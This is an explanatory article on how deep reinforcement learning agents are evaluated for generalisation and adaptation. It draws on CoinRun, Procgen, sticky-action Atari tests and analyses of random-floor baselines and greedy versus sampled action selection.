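# Generalisation and adaptation as separate goals in evaluating deep reinforcement learning agents

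## Training and testing an agent on many environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions, so the program can work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game or the sensor readings of a robot. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, control robots, and cut the energy use of data centres.

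Conditions after training usually differ from conditions during it. A robot that learned to walk in a simulator has to walk on a real floor, and a car that learned to drive in one city may have to drive in another. Researchers test either how well an agent performs immediately in the new conditions, which is called generalisation, or how well it improves with experience there, which is called adaptation. These are different goals, although the research literature has often used one word for both.

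### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive one for taking the coin. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

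The *agent* is the program that controls the character, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen, and picks an action, such as moving right or jumping. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode. In CoinRun, the return is either the value of the coin or zero. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations.

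The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as five parts, (S, A, R, T, p):

- S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the game at one moment: where the character, the coin and every obstacle are, and how they are moving.
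- A is the set of actions.
- R is the reward function, which gives the reward for each step.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. This part is also known as the dynamics. In CoinRun it covers such things as how far a jump carries.
- p(s₀) is the probability distribution of the starting state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single screen image may leave out part of the state, such as the direction an obstacle is moving, so a fuller version of the model adds an observation function φ that turns each state into what the agent sees.

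The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 because an optimal CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin 50 steps away then counts for about 95% of its value, and a coin 500 steps away for about 61%. Researchers apply the discount during training but normally report game scores as undiscounted totals.

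Two training algorithms, DQN and PPO, recur in the experiments. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, which trains a network to estimate, from the last few screen images, how much future reward each action will bring. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy to favour actions that turned out well. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the policy much in any one update.

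### Why a score in the training environment proves little

For years researchers mostly reported how well an agent did in the environment where it had trained. The two dominant families of test were the Arcade Learning Environment, which offers dozens of games for the Atari 2600 home console, and simulated robots that hop, walk or swim in a physics engine named MuJoCo. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, researchers routinely hold back some examples for the final test. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that reinforcement learning research tended instead to "train on the test set".

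The Atari results were impressive evidence that DQN was a general algorithm, since it learned many games with one network design and one training procedure. However, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. A policy's score on its own game also did not measure how it would cope with even a small change to that game.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that each Atari game in the original system started in the same state, and that the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without responding to what happened in the game. To show how far memorisation can go, the paper tests an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history of actions and screens it has visited, replays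 the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of something better. Nothing it stores about one screen carries over to a similar one.

They then added a rule called sticky actions. At every time step, the environment has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. A memorised sequence of actions soon goes wrong under this rule, but a policy that uses the screen as input can adjust. The table gives the average scores after 50 million frames of play.

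| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the memoriser scored about twice as high as DQN until randomness was added. DQN's score then dropped little or not at all, so it had clearly learned more than a fixed sequence of actions.

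Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sticky actions address memorisation only superficially, because the agent still meets nearly identical states. Later evidence supports them. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took agents trained with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25 and altered the games by editing the console's memory, mostly in ways that made play easier. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to rely on the paddle's position to return it. Their performance fell when the opponent stood still while the ball approached the agent. Over 17 games, every type of agent in the study did significantly worse on the altered versions, although one of them, IMPALA, still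 averaged above the human reference score.

The MuJoCo tasks have a similar weakness because their episodes begin in almost the same posture every time. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that policies trained from this narrow range of starting postures often fail when the range is broader. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated walker that walks very well when it starts upright and close to its usual gait. After a small push, it falls over and cannot get up, because its policy is good only in the states it visited during training.

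Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the observations altogether. Their controller moves each joint along a simple wave, with about a dozen adjustable numbers in all. On five standard MuJoCo tasks it performed about as well as PPO, though another algorithm, SAC, did better on most of them. A policy can therefore get a respectable score on these tasks without reacting to anything.

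A high score in the training environment doesn't show whether an agent has memorised that environment or learned something more general. Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated this with Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Their agents played a fixed sequence of levels, advancing after each success until a failure ended the episode, which is roughly how Atari training works. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing the same agents on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

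### Contexts, seeds and generated levels

The remedy is to train an agent on some versions of an environment and test it on others. This requires an environment with many versions and a way to describe the whole collection. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) provided such a description in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a website serves customers whose behaviour depends on age, location, device and other factors that stay fixed during a visit, and the site has to work out what kind of customer it is dealing with. They called this hidden, fixed parameter the *context*.

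A *contextual MDP* is a family of MDPs, one for each context c, together with a probability distribution p(c) over the contexts. Each episode begins by drawing c from p(c) and then the starting state from p(s₀ | c). The dynamics, observations and rewards may all depend on c as well as on the state and action, and c stays fixed until the episode ends. Kirk and colleagues formalise this by making the context one component of the state and giving probability zero to any transition that would change it. Each value of c defines one ordinary MDP, called an *environment instance*. In CoinRun, each level is an instance.

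The context can therefore vary four things. The driving examples in the table follow Kirk and colleagues.

| What varies | Symbol | In a game like CoinRun | In driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | p(s₀ \| c) | where the obstacles stand | the location |
| Dynamics | T | how strongly gravity pulls the character down | the road surface |
| Observations | φ | the artwork of walls and background | weather and light |
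| Reward | R | which of several objects is worth collecting | the destination |

The layout of a level belongs to the starting state because a state describes everything in the level, including obstacles. Procgen games vary only the starting state and the observations, so the gravity and reward examples for the game are hypothetical. These two are also the most common choices elsewhere. Of 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Rearranging or recolouring objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is also difficult because the policy often needs some indication of the current goal. If two episodes look identical but reward opposite behaviour, no single policy can do well in both from the start.

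How much of the context an agent can observe varies from case to case. A doctor's software might treat each patient as a context and read part of it from the medical record, but the patient's response to a drug is unknown until the patient takes it. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for making such characteristics explicit in training. It also notes that a policy trained on a range of related environments without this explicit information is often suboptimal in each one.

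In many benchmarks, the context is just a *seed*, the number that starts a computer's pseudo-random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" choices. *Procedural generation* uses those choices to build an environment instance. *DiscoGen* (2026) contrasts using rules to create levels automatically with designing each one by hand. In Procgen, the generator determines the level layout, the artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. CoinRun has 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

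Seeds are convenient, but a seed's number does not describe the level it generates. Level 7 is no more like level 8 than level 5,000, and a researcher who wants only levels with wider gaps cannot select them by seed. Other benchmarks use a list of parameters as the context, such as the friction of a surface or the angle of a camera, which lets researchers directly control what differs between training and testing.

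In a *train/test split*, the experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and rescales p(c) within each set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent trains only on contexts from the training set. Environments kept out of training and used for the test are called *held-out* environments. In the easier setting of Procgen, the usual training set is 200 seeds, and the test draws from all seeds. A test level could therefore also be a training level, but this is unlikely enough to ignore. In CoinRun, for example, with 500 training levels out of 2³², the chance that a random test level is one of them is about one in 8.6 million.

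### Two questions about a held-out environment

Suppose an agent has trained on 500 CoinRun levels and is then given a new one. We can measure how well it performs immediately, using only what it learned in training, and how well it performs after it has had a chance to learn from its own attempts at the new level.

Two OpenAI benchmarks from 2018 address these different questions, although both papers have "generalization" in their titles and three researchers worked on both. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues measured performance on the test levels with no further change to the network. Nichol and colleagues built their benchmark from the levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, with 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. The agent plays each test level for a million time steps, roughly 18 hours of game time, and can keep learning throughout. Its score is the average over all the episodes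 in that period.

Researchers still use the terms "generalisation" and "adaptation" inconsistently. Blüml and colleagues use "zero-shot adaptation" for a test that allows no learning between the original game and the altered one. An older usage, which Kirk and colleagues mention but set aside, applies "generalisation" to unfamiliar states within a single MDP. To tell whether a published score measures generalisation or adaptation, a reader has to check what experience the agent could gain in the test environments and whether it could learn from that experience before scoring ended.

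## Generalisation: performance on unseen environments with no further learning

### The zero-shot objective

Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation problem *zero-shot policy transfer*. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the test environments before scoring begins. An experimenter sets up such a problem in four steps:

1. Choose a contextual MDP, M, with a set of contexts C. In Procgen, each game is one contextual MDP and C contains all its seeds.
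2. Choose the train/test split: a training set C_train and a test set C_test, both from within C. M|C_train and M|C_test stand for M restricted to each set.
3. Fix how much experience the learning algorithm may collect in M|C_train: N_s time steps and N_e episodes.
4. Score the finished policy π by its expected return on the test contexts:

J(π) = R(π, M|C_test) = E_c[ R(π, M_c) ], with c drawn from the test contexts.

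Here M_c is the environment instance for context c, and R(π, M_c) is the policy's expected return from one episode in that instance. In Procgen's easy setting, N_s is 25 million steps and N_e is unlimited.

The score covers a single episode, so an agent cannot raise it by practising a level several times. Under the definition, the policy can still use everything it has observed and done since the episode began. A robot with memory could notice in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and then walk more carefully. Some algorithms choose which training contexts to practise most. Kirk and colleagues allow this as a variant of the problem, provided the algorithm samples only from C_train.

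They give two practical reasons for studying generalisation without further learning. First, current agents need a great deal of trial and error, some of it dangerous, so most of their training has to happen in simulation or on recorded data. Even an agent that will keep learning after deployment must therefore perform reasonably well from the start. Second, engineers can verify or audit a fixed policy once, whereas a policy that keeps changing may need a new audit after each update.

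No algorithm can generalise to arbitrary new contexts. One can easily construct a contextual MDP whose training contexts carry no useful information about the test contexts, so every benchmark relies on an assumption connecting the two. The most common assumption is that both sets come from the same distribution, as when an experimenter draws training and test seeds at random for one generator. This assumption fails when a robot moves from a simulator to a real building.

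The *generalisation gap* compares the two sets:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test).

A policy that solves 98% of its training levels and 71% of new ones has a generalisation gap of 27 percentage points. Researchers can improve the test score by raising the training score without widening the gap, by shrinking the gap, or both. Kirk and colleagues recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, because a random policy has a gap of about zero. For the same reason, Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that every gap should be reported with the score of a random policy.

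### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to find out how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle new ones. They trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million time steps, and the one with unlimited levels encountered about two million different levels.

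They kept the trained networks fixed and measured average performance over 10,000 episodes, drawing levels from the training set for one score and from the full generator for the other. They repeated the whole experiment five times, generating a new training set each time.

They also compared two network designs. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and was a standard choice for Atari games. IMPALA-CNN has 15 layers, with shortcuts that let information skip some of them. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin.

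| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
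| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed on a third of new levels. Cobbe and colleagues describe Nature-CNN's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. As the training set grew from 100 to 16,000 levels, the gap between the network's training and test scores shrank by 31 points. About 21 of those points came from better test scores and the other 10 from worse training scores, because the small network could no longer master every level in a large set.

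With 4,000 training levels, the deeper IMPALA-CNN solved 96% of new levels, more than Nature-CNN solved with an unlimited supply of training levels. With only 100 training levels, the two networks did equally well on new levels, so the better network did not make up for a very small training set. A larger version of IMPALA-CNN, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer, generalised better still. Beyond that size, Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns.

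The number of training levels needed to generalise also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the exit of a maze while seeing only a small patch around itself. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved only 87% of new ones, and reaching 98% took 64,000 training mazes. CoinRun agents with the same kind of image-processing network needed about a tenth as many levels for a similar result, although the maze agents also had a memory component.

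The third game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over a larger level. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. As the training set grew, the training score fell to 10.4 at 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The later rise differs from supervised learning, where a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large collection of levels works as a curriculum because it contains enough easy levels to teach skills that also help on the hard ones.

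### Regularisation and added randomness

Supervised learning has a standard set of techniques against overfitting, known as *regularisation*. Reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used them, presumably because the techniques bring no visible benefit when the training and test environments are the same. Cobbe and colleagues tried four of them on IMPALA-CNN agents with a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels:

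- **L2 regularisation** adds a penalty for large network weights. It noticeably reduced the gap, and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 worked best.
- **Dropout** switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. It had a smaller effect than L2 regularisation and worked best with a dropout probability of 0.1.
- **Data augmentation** alters the training images. In this version, randomly placed rectangles of random colours covered parts of the screen.
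- **Batch normalisation** rescales the signals inside the network using averages over a batch of data. It raised the test score significantly.

Cobbe and colleagues found that combining data augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation gave only slightly better test scores than using the best of the three alone. They infer that the three may address similar underlying causes of poor generalisation.

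Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these techniques. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced the agent's action with a random one at some fraction of time steps or increased PPO's *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that favours policies which spread their choices over several actions. Both methods improved test scores by a similar amount, but they slowed learning, so these runs lasted 512 million steps, twice the usual length. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining the added randomness with the other techniques and could not identify why. They expected the benefit to vary between environments and to be smaller where the environment is already unpredictable.

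### Procgen

Results from CoinRun, a single simple game, might not hold elsewhere, so Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen's other 15 games around different demands. In BigFish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish and has to avoid larger ones. In Leaper, as in the arcade game *Frogger*, the player crosses busy roads and then a river on floating logs. In Maze, a mouse must find one piece of cheese in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks that guard a gem. Every game uses the same 15 actions and 64 by 64 pixel images, so researchers can train one network design on all of them. The designers believe more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable.

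The benchmark has two settings. In the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps and takes about three hours. In both, the test draws from all levels at the same difficulty. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because test scores begin to improve at around that number.

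To find this region, they trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in every game. In almost all the games, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score in many games, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. Doubling and quadrupling the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN improved test scores, while Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

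The games use different scoring systems, so researchers normally report a rescaled score:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_max is the best achievable score or an estimate of it. To set R_min, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen. A normalised score of 0 means that the agent did no better than this blind policy. In CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, because the blind policy reaches the coin about half the time.

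### Procgen results from 2024 to 2026

Recent gains have come largely from changes to the network. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave the agent several consecutive frames at once, used convolutions that span time as well as space, and widened the layers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, these changes and recent advances in training algorithms together cut the average shortfall from 0.58 to 0.36.

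Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, changed a single step in IMPALA-CNN. The last convolutional layer of their double-width network produces 64 maps of 8 by 8 values. The standard design passes all 4,096 values to the next layer, which therefore holds 73% of the network's weights. Trumpp and colleagues replaced each map with its average, leaving 64 values and reducing the network from about 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million. In their comparison across network widths, the largest version with averaging scored 17% higher on test levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer parameters. The biggest improvements came in games where the camera does not follow the player's character. Averaging discards most of the information about where something appeared on the screen, and Trumpp and colleagues think this prevents the policy from depending on exact positions.

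In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a network that represents observations in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits the way possible futures branch out from each decision. Earlier hyperbolic agents had trained unstably, so the new agent, Hyper++, adds several stabilising components. After training on 200 easy levels with PPO, Hyper++ reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all scores) of 0.41 on test levels, against 0.26 for an ordinary network. However, an ordinary network with the same stabilising components reached 0.35, so most of the improvement did not depend on hyperbolic geometry.

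With a stronger training algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient, Hyper++ scored 0.52 on test levels and the ordinary network scored 0.47. These are averages, and results differed widely between games. The table shows Hyper++'s scores with this algorithm on seven games, rescaled using the constants from the original benchmark.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.98 | 0.92 |
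| BossFight | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CoinRun | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| StarPilot | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Jumper | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Maze | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Heist | 0.29 | 0.01 |

In the shooting games BossFight and StarPilot, the agent played new levels almost as well as familiar ones. In Jumper and Maze, where the player must find a route through a maze-like layout, it lost most of its score on new levels. On new Heist levels, it did no better than the blind policy. The ordinary network showed the same pattern in these games.

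*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) introduces Procgen-HD, a version of the 16 Procgen games with adjustable image resolution. The paper compares IMPALA-CNN with the averaging network of Trumpp and colleagues at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, and links higher resolution to better generalisation.

These figures can't be used to rank the agents because the papers use different algorithms, network sizes and ways of averaging. Settings with the same name can also differ. Trumpp and colleagues' hard setting has 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, while the original has 500 levels and 200 million steps. Across the results, agents trained on a few hundred levels still fall well short of a perfect score on new ones.

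### What a test set can vary

When seeds are the only contexts, an experimenter has little to decide except how many of them to use for training. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- **One training context.** The agent trains on a single level and the test covers all levels. Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark based purely on seeds that does this, probably because it is too difficult.
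- **A small set of training contexts.** The set is small enough for an agent to do well on it without doing well in general. Both settings of Procgen work this way.
- **Nearly all contexts.** The experimenter holds back a few seeds for testing and trains on the rest. This rules out memorisation but is otherwise a weak test of generalisation. Kirk and colleagues still want it to replace testing on the training environment as the default throughout reinforcement learning.

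An environment with adjustable parameters allows more specific tests. The experimenter can train an agent on a range of values for each parameter, then test it inside that range (*interpolation*) or outside it (*extrapolation*). If certain values never occur together in training, the experimenter can also test *combinatorial interpolation*, in which each value occurred in training but the combination did not.

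Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that has adjustable friction and gravity. In some training episodes, friction lies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training contexts form two lines that meet at (1, 1).

| Test context (friction, gravity) | Relation to training | Type of test |
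|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | on the training lines | interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | both values familiar, never together | combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | friction below the training range | extrapolation in one factor |
| (1.1, 1.5) | both values above the training range | extrapolation in two factors |

A test point can change category when the training set changes. If friction and gravity had varied independently between 0.5 and 1, the training contexts would fill a square, and (0.5, 0.9) would test ordinary interpolation. The agent could also have learned that the two factors can change separately. It never sees this in the original training set, which makes every new combination harder.

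The survey's definition of combinatorial interpolation does not quite match its example. The definition refers to the *convex hull* of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), in which friction and gravity always add up to at least 1.5. The survey's two example points add up to 1.0 and 1.4, so they lie outside the triangle, though they fit the broader description of familiar values in an unfamiliar combination. A context such as (0.8, 0.8) fits both the definition and the broader description, and a paper reporting this kind of test needs to state which one it uses.

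Some factors have no natural order. There is a friction value halfway between 0.5 and 1, but nothing halfway between a forest background and a desert one. For unordered factors, Kirk and colleagues count a test as interpolation if the agent saw each option in training and the combination with other factors is new. They expect difficulty to increase in this order:

1. interpolation along an ordered factor
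2. interpolation with an unordered factor
3. extrapolation along an ordered factor
4. extrapolation to an option of an unordered factor that the agent has never seen.

They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate successfully, since nothing in training determines what the policy should do with entirely new values. It would need additional help, such as a network design that builds in a correct assumption about the variation, knowledge from related environments, or adaptation during the test. Benchmarks that train on a single context and test on many mostly vary only the environment's appearance, which leaves the correct behaviour unchanged.

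### The objection to seed-only benchmarks

Suppose an agent solves 80% of new CoinRun levels. It might be failing on wide chasms, on levels with many enemies, or against unfamiliar backgrounds, and the seeds of the failed levels do not show which. Kirk and colleagues object that a benchmark based purely on seeds measures generalisation only in a broad sense and cannot isolate the kind of variation that causes an agent to fail. Researchers also cannot easily confirm that a test level contains a combination of features absent from training. They could label the generated levels afterwards or expose the generator's hidden parameters, but either would take considerable work.

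Trumpp and colleagues tested whether their network, which uses averaging, reacted less than a standard network to the absolute position of objects on the screen. Choosing different seeds could not answer this, so they used BigFish's game engine to draw the fish separately from the background, moved all the fish together by up to eight pixels in each direction, and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. The standard network's action probabilities varied substantially with these shifts, while those of the network with averaging stayed fairly stable.

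Kirk and colleagues want to keep procedural generation because designers could not produce enough variety by hand. Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about the *Sonic* benchmark, where agents struggled to generalise from the few levels available and progress was hard to measure. Kirk and colleagues propose a mixed design in which a generator fills in the details and the researcher controls the main factors, and they give Obstacle Tower and MiniHack as existing examples. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts but lets the researcher set the visual style and, to some extent, the complexity of the layout. In MiniHack, a researcher can use a description language to specify as much of a level as an experiment requires and have the rest generated randomly.

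With a mixed design, an experimenter could train an agent on thousands of random layouts in three visual styles, then test it separately on new layouts in a familiar style and new layouts in a fourth style. If performance dropped only in the fourth style, that would suggest the problem was appearance. This method can only isolate factors that the designers made adjustable, so tests on random seeds are still useful for finding failures that nobody anticipated.

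*C-Procgen* (2023) adds this kind of control to Procgen. It gives each of the 16 games adjustable parameters for its mechanics, the player character's abilities, map complexity and game-specific features.

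## What the gap between training and test scores measures

On its own, a generalisation gap does not show how good the training and test scores are. Take three hypothetical policies for the same game:

| Policy | Training score | Test score | Gap | Test score above random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Random | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller gap does not mean a better policy. Ranking the three policies from smallest gap to largest puts the random policy first and the strong policy last, which is the reverse of their order by test score. The strong policy has the largest gap because its training score was the furthest above random play, so it had more points that it could lose. It scored 6 points above random play in training and kept 4 of them on new levels, while the weak policy scored 2 points above random play and kept 1.5.

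Kirk and colleagues give two reasons to report the gap alongside the test score. The gap can help users choose between two algorithms with very similar test scores. It can also help a user who would accept a lower average score in return for more certainty. Benchmark tasks are often very unlike the task an agent will eventually do, and the performance of reinforcement learning algorithms varies greatly with the task and the training settings. If algorithm A has a better test score than algorithm B but a much larger gap, a user with a new task might prefer B, because its performance is less likely to fall far below its training score.

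That reasoning assumes the new task differs from training in roughly the way the test levels did. Kirk and colleagues add that the size of a gap may mean little when training and test rewards are not comparable.

### Measuring the random floor

Keshari calls the return of a policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random the *random floor*. Procgen's normalised scale sets its zero at the blind policy's score, which is a single published constant for each game. Keshari instead measured the random floor on both the training and held-out levels, using the same evaluation code as for the trained policies, and this measurement takes only minutes. In most games, the random floor is also easier to beat than the blind policy's score. In CoinRun, random play averaged 3.28 on held-out levels, compared with 5 for the blind policy.

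Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels in each of eight Procgen games. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the standard length. Each game had six runs, three with the IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. After training, each policy played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on held-out levels. The random policy played the same levels.

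### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest one

A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. During a test, the evaluation code can *sample* an action from those probabilities or act *greedily* by always taking the most likely one. The table shows average returns on held-out levels for the same trained weights under both rules.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
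|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored five times the floor, while the greedy policy scored below the floor in all six runs. A researcher who tested only the greedy policy would conclude that the agent had learned nothing useful. But the greedy policy scored higher than the sampled policy in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs, so no fixed correction converts between greedy and sampled scores.

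Keshari considers two reasons why greedy play could be worse than random play. First, the most likely action may be only slightly more probable than the others. A greedy policy takes it every time and can repeat the same failing behaviour until the episode ends, whereas a random policy would eventually escape. Second, several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move the player left. If the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and gives moving down 0.25, the total probability of moving left is 0.6, but greedy play moves down.

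Keshari tested the second idea by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most likely one. This changed the kind of action chosen on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but both policies stayed below the floor. The result is consistent with the explanation about repeated failures but doesn't prove it.

Duplicate actions also complicate a common check on whether training has finished. Researchers often look at a policy's *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. By the cut-offs Keshari chose, entropy was high enough in six of the eight games to suggest possible undertraining. Sampled policies in four of those six, including Miner, were clearly above the floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

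The gap also depends on whether the agent samples its actions or plays greedily. In Heist, the gap was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy play. But the greedy policy scored worse than random play on both training levels (1.16 against 3.54) and held-out levels (0.45 against 3.15), so its smaller gap is not evidence that it generalises better.

### More training in Heist

Heist awards 10 points for a solved level and none otherwise. After 8 million steps, the sampled policies solved about 29% of held-out levels, and random play solved about 32%. Keshari extended the training to 25 million steps in Heist and two other games.

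| Heist, sampled actions | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The agents became much better on the levels they practised, but their return on new levels remained statistically indistinguishable from that of random play, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.73 to +0.44 for the difference. There is therefore no sign that any of their skill carried over to new levels, although the gap of 3.94 between training and test scores might suggest that some did. Hyper++ also failed on new Heist levels, so the problem is not limited to Keshari's agents.

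The longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and updated the policy about 381 times instead of 1,953. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of training length.

A random policy also had a gap of 0.39 between training and test scores, although it cannot have memorised anything. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, given the number of episodes, but it is a quarter of the trained policies' gap after 8 million steps. This is a reason to measure the random policy's score on both training and test levels.

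A smaller gap can misleadingly suggest better generalisation, even when the statistics are sound. After 25 million steps in Heist, the IMPALA network's gap was 1.06 points larger than the multi-scale network's, with a p-value below 0.001. However, both networks scored close to the floor on held-out levels, and about a third of the difference came from IMPALA's higher training score. Keshari calls the difference in gaps a real measurement but weak evidence about generalisation.

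### What twelve codebases do

Keshari also read the evaluation code released with twelve Procgen projects between 2019 and 2025, including the original benchmark. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. In nine of these, the code that runs the evaluation does not explicitly set how actions are selected, and they are sampled because of a default setting or because the evaluation reuses the training code.

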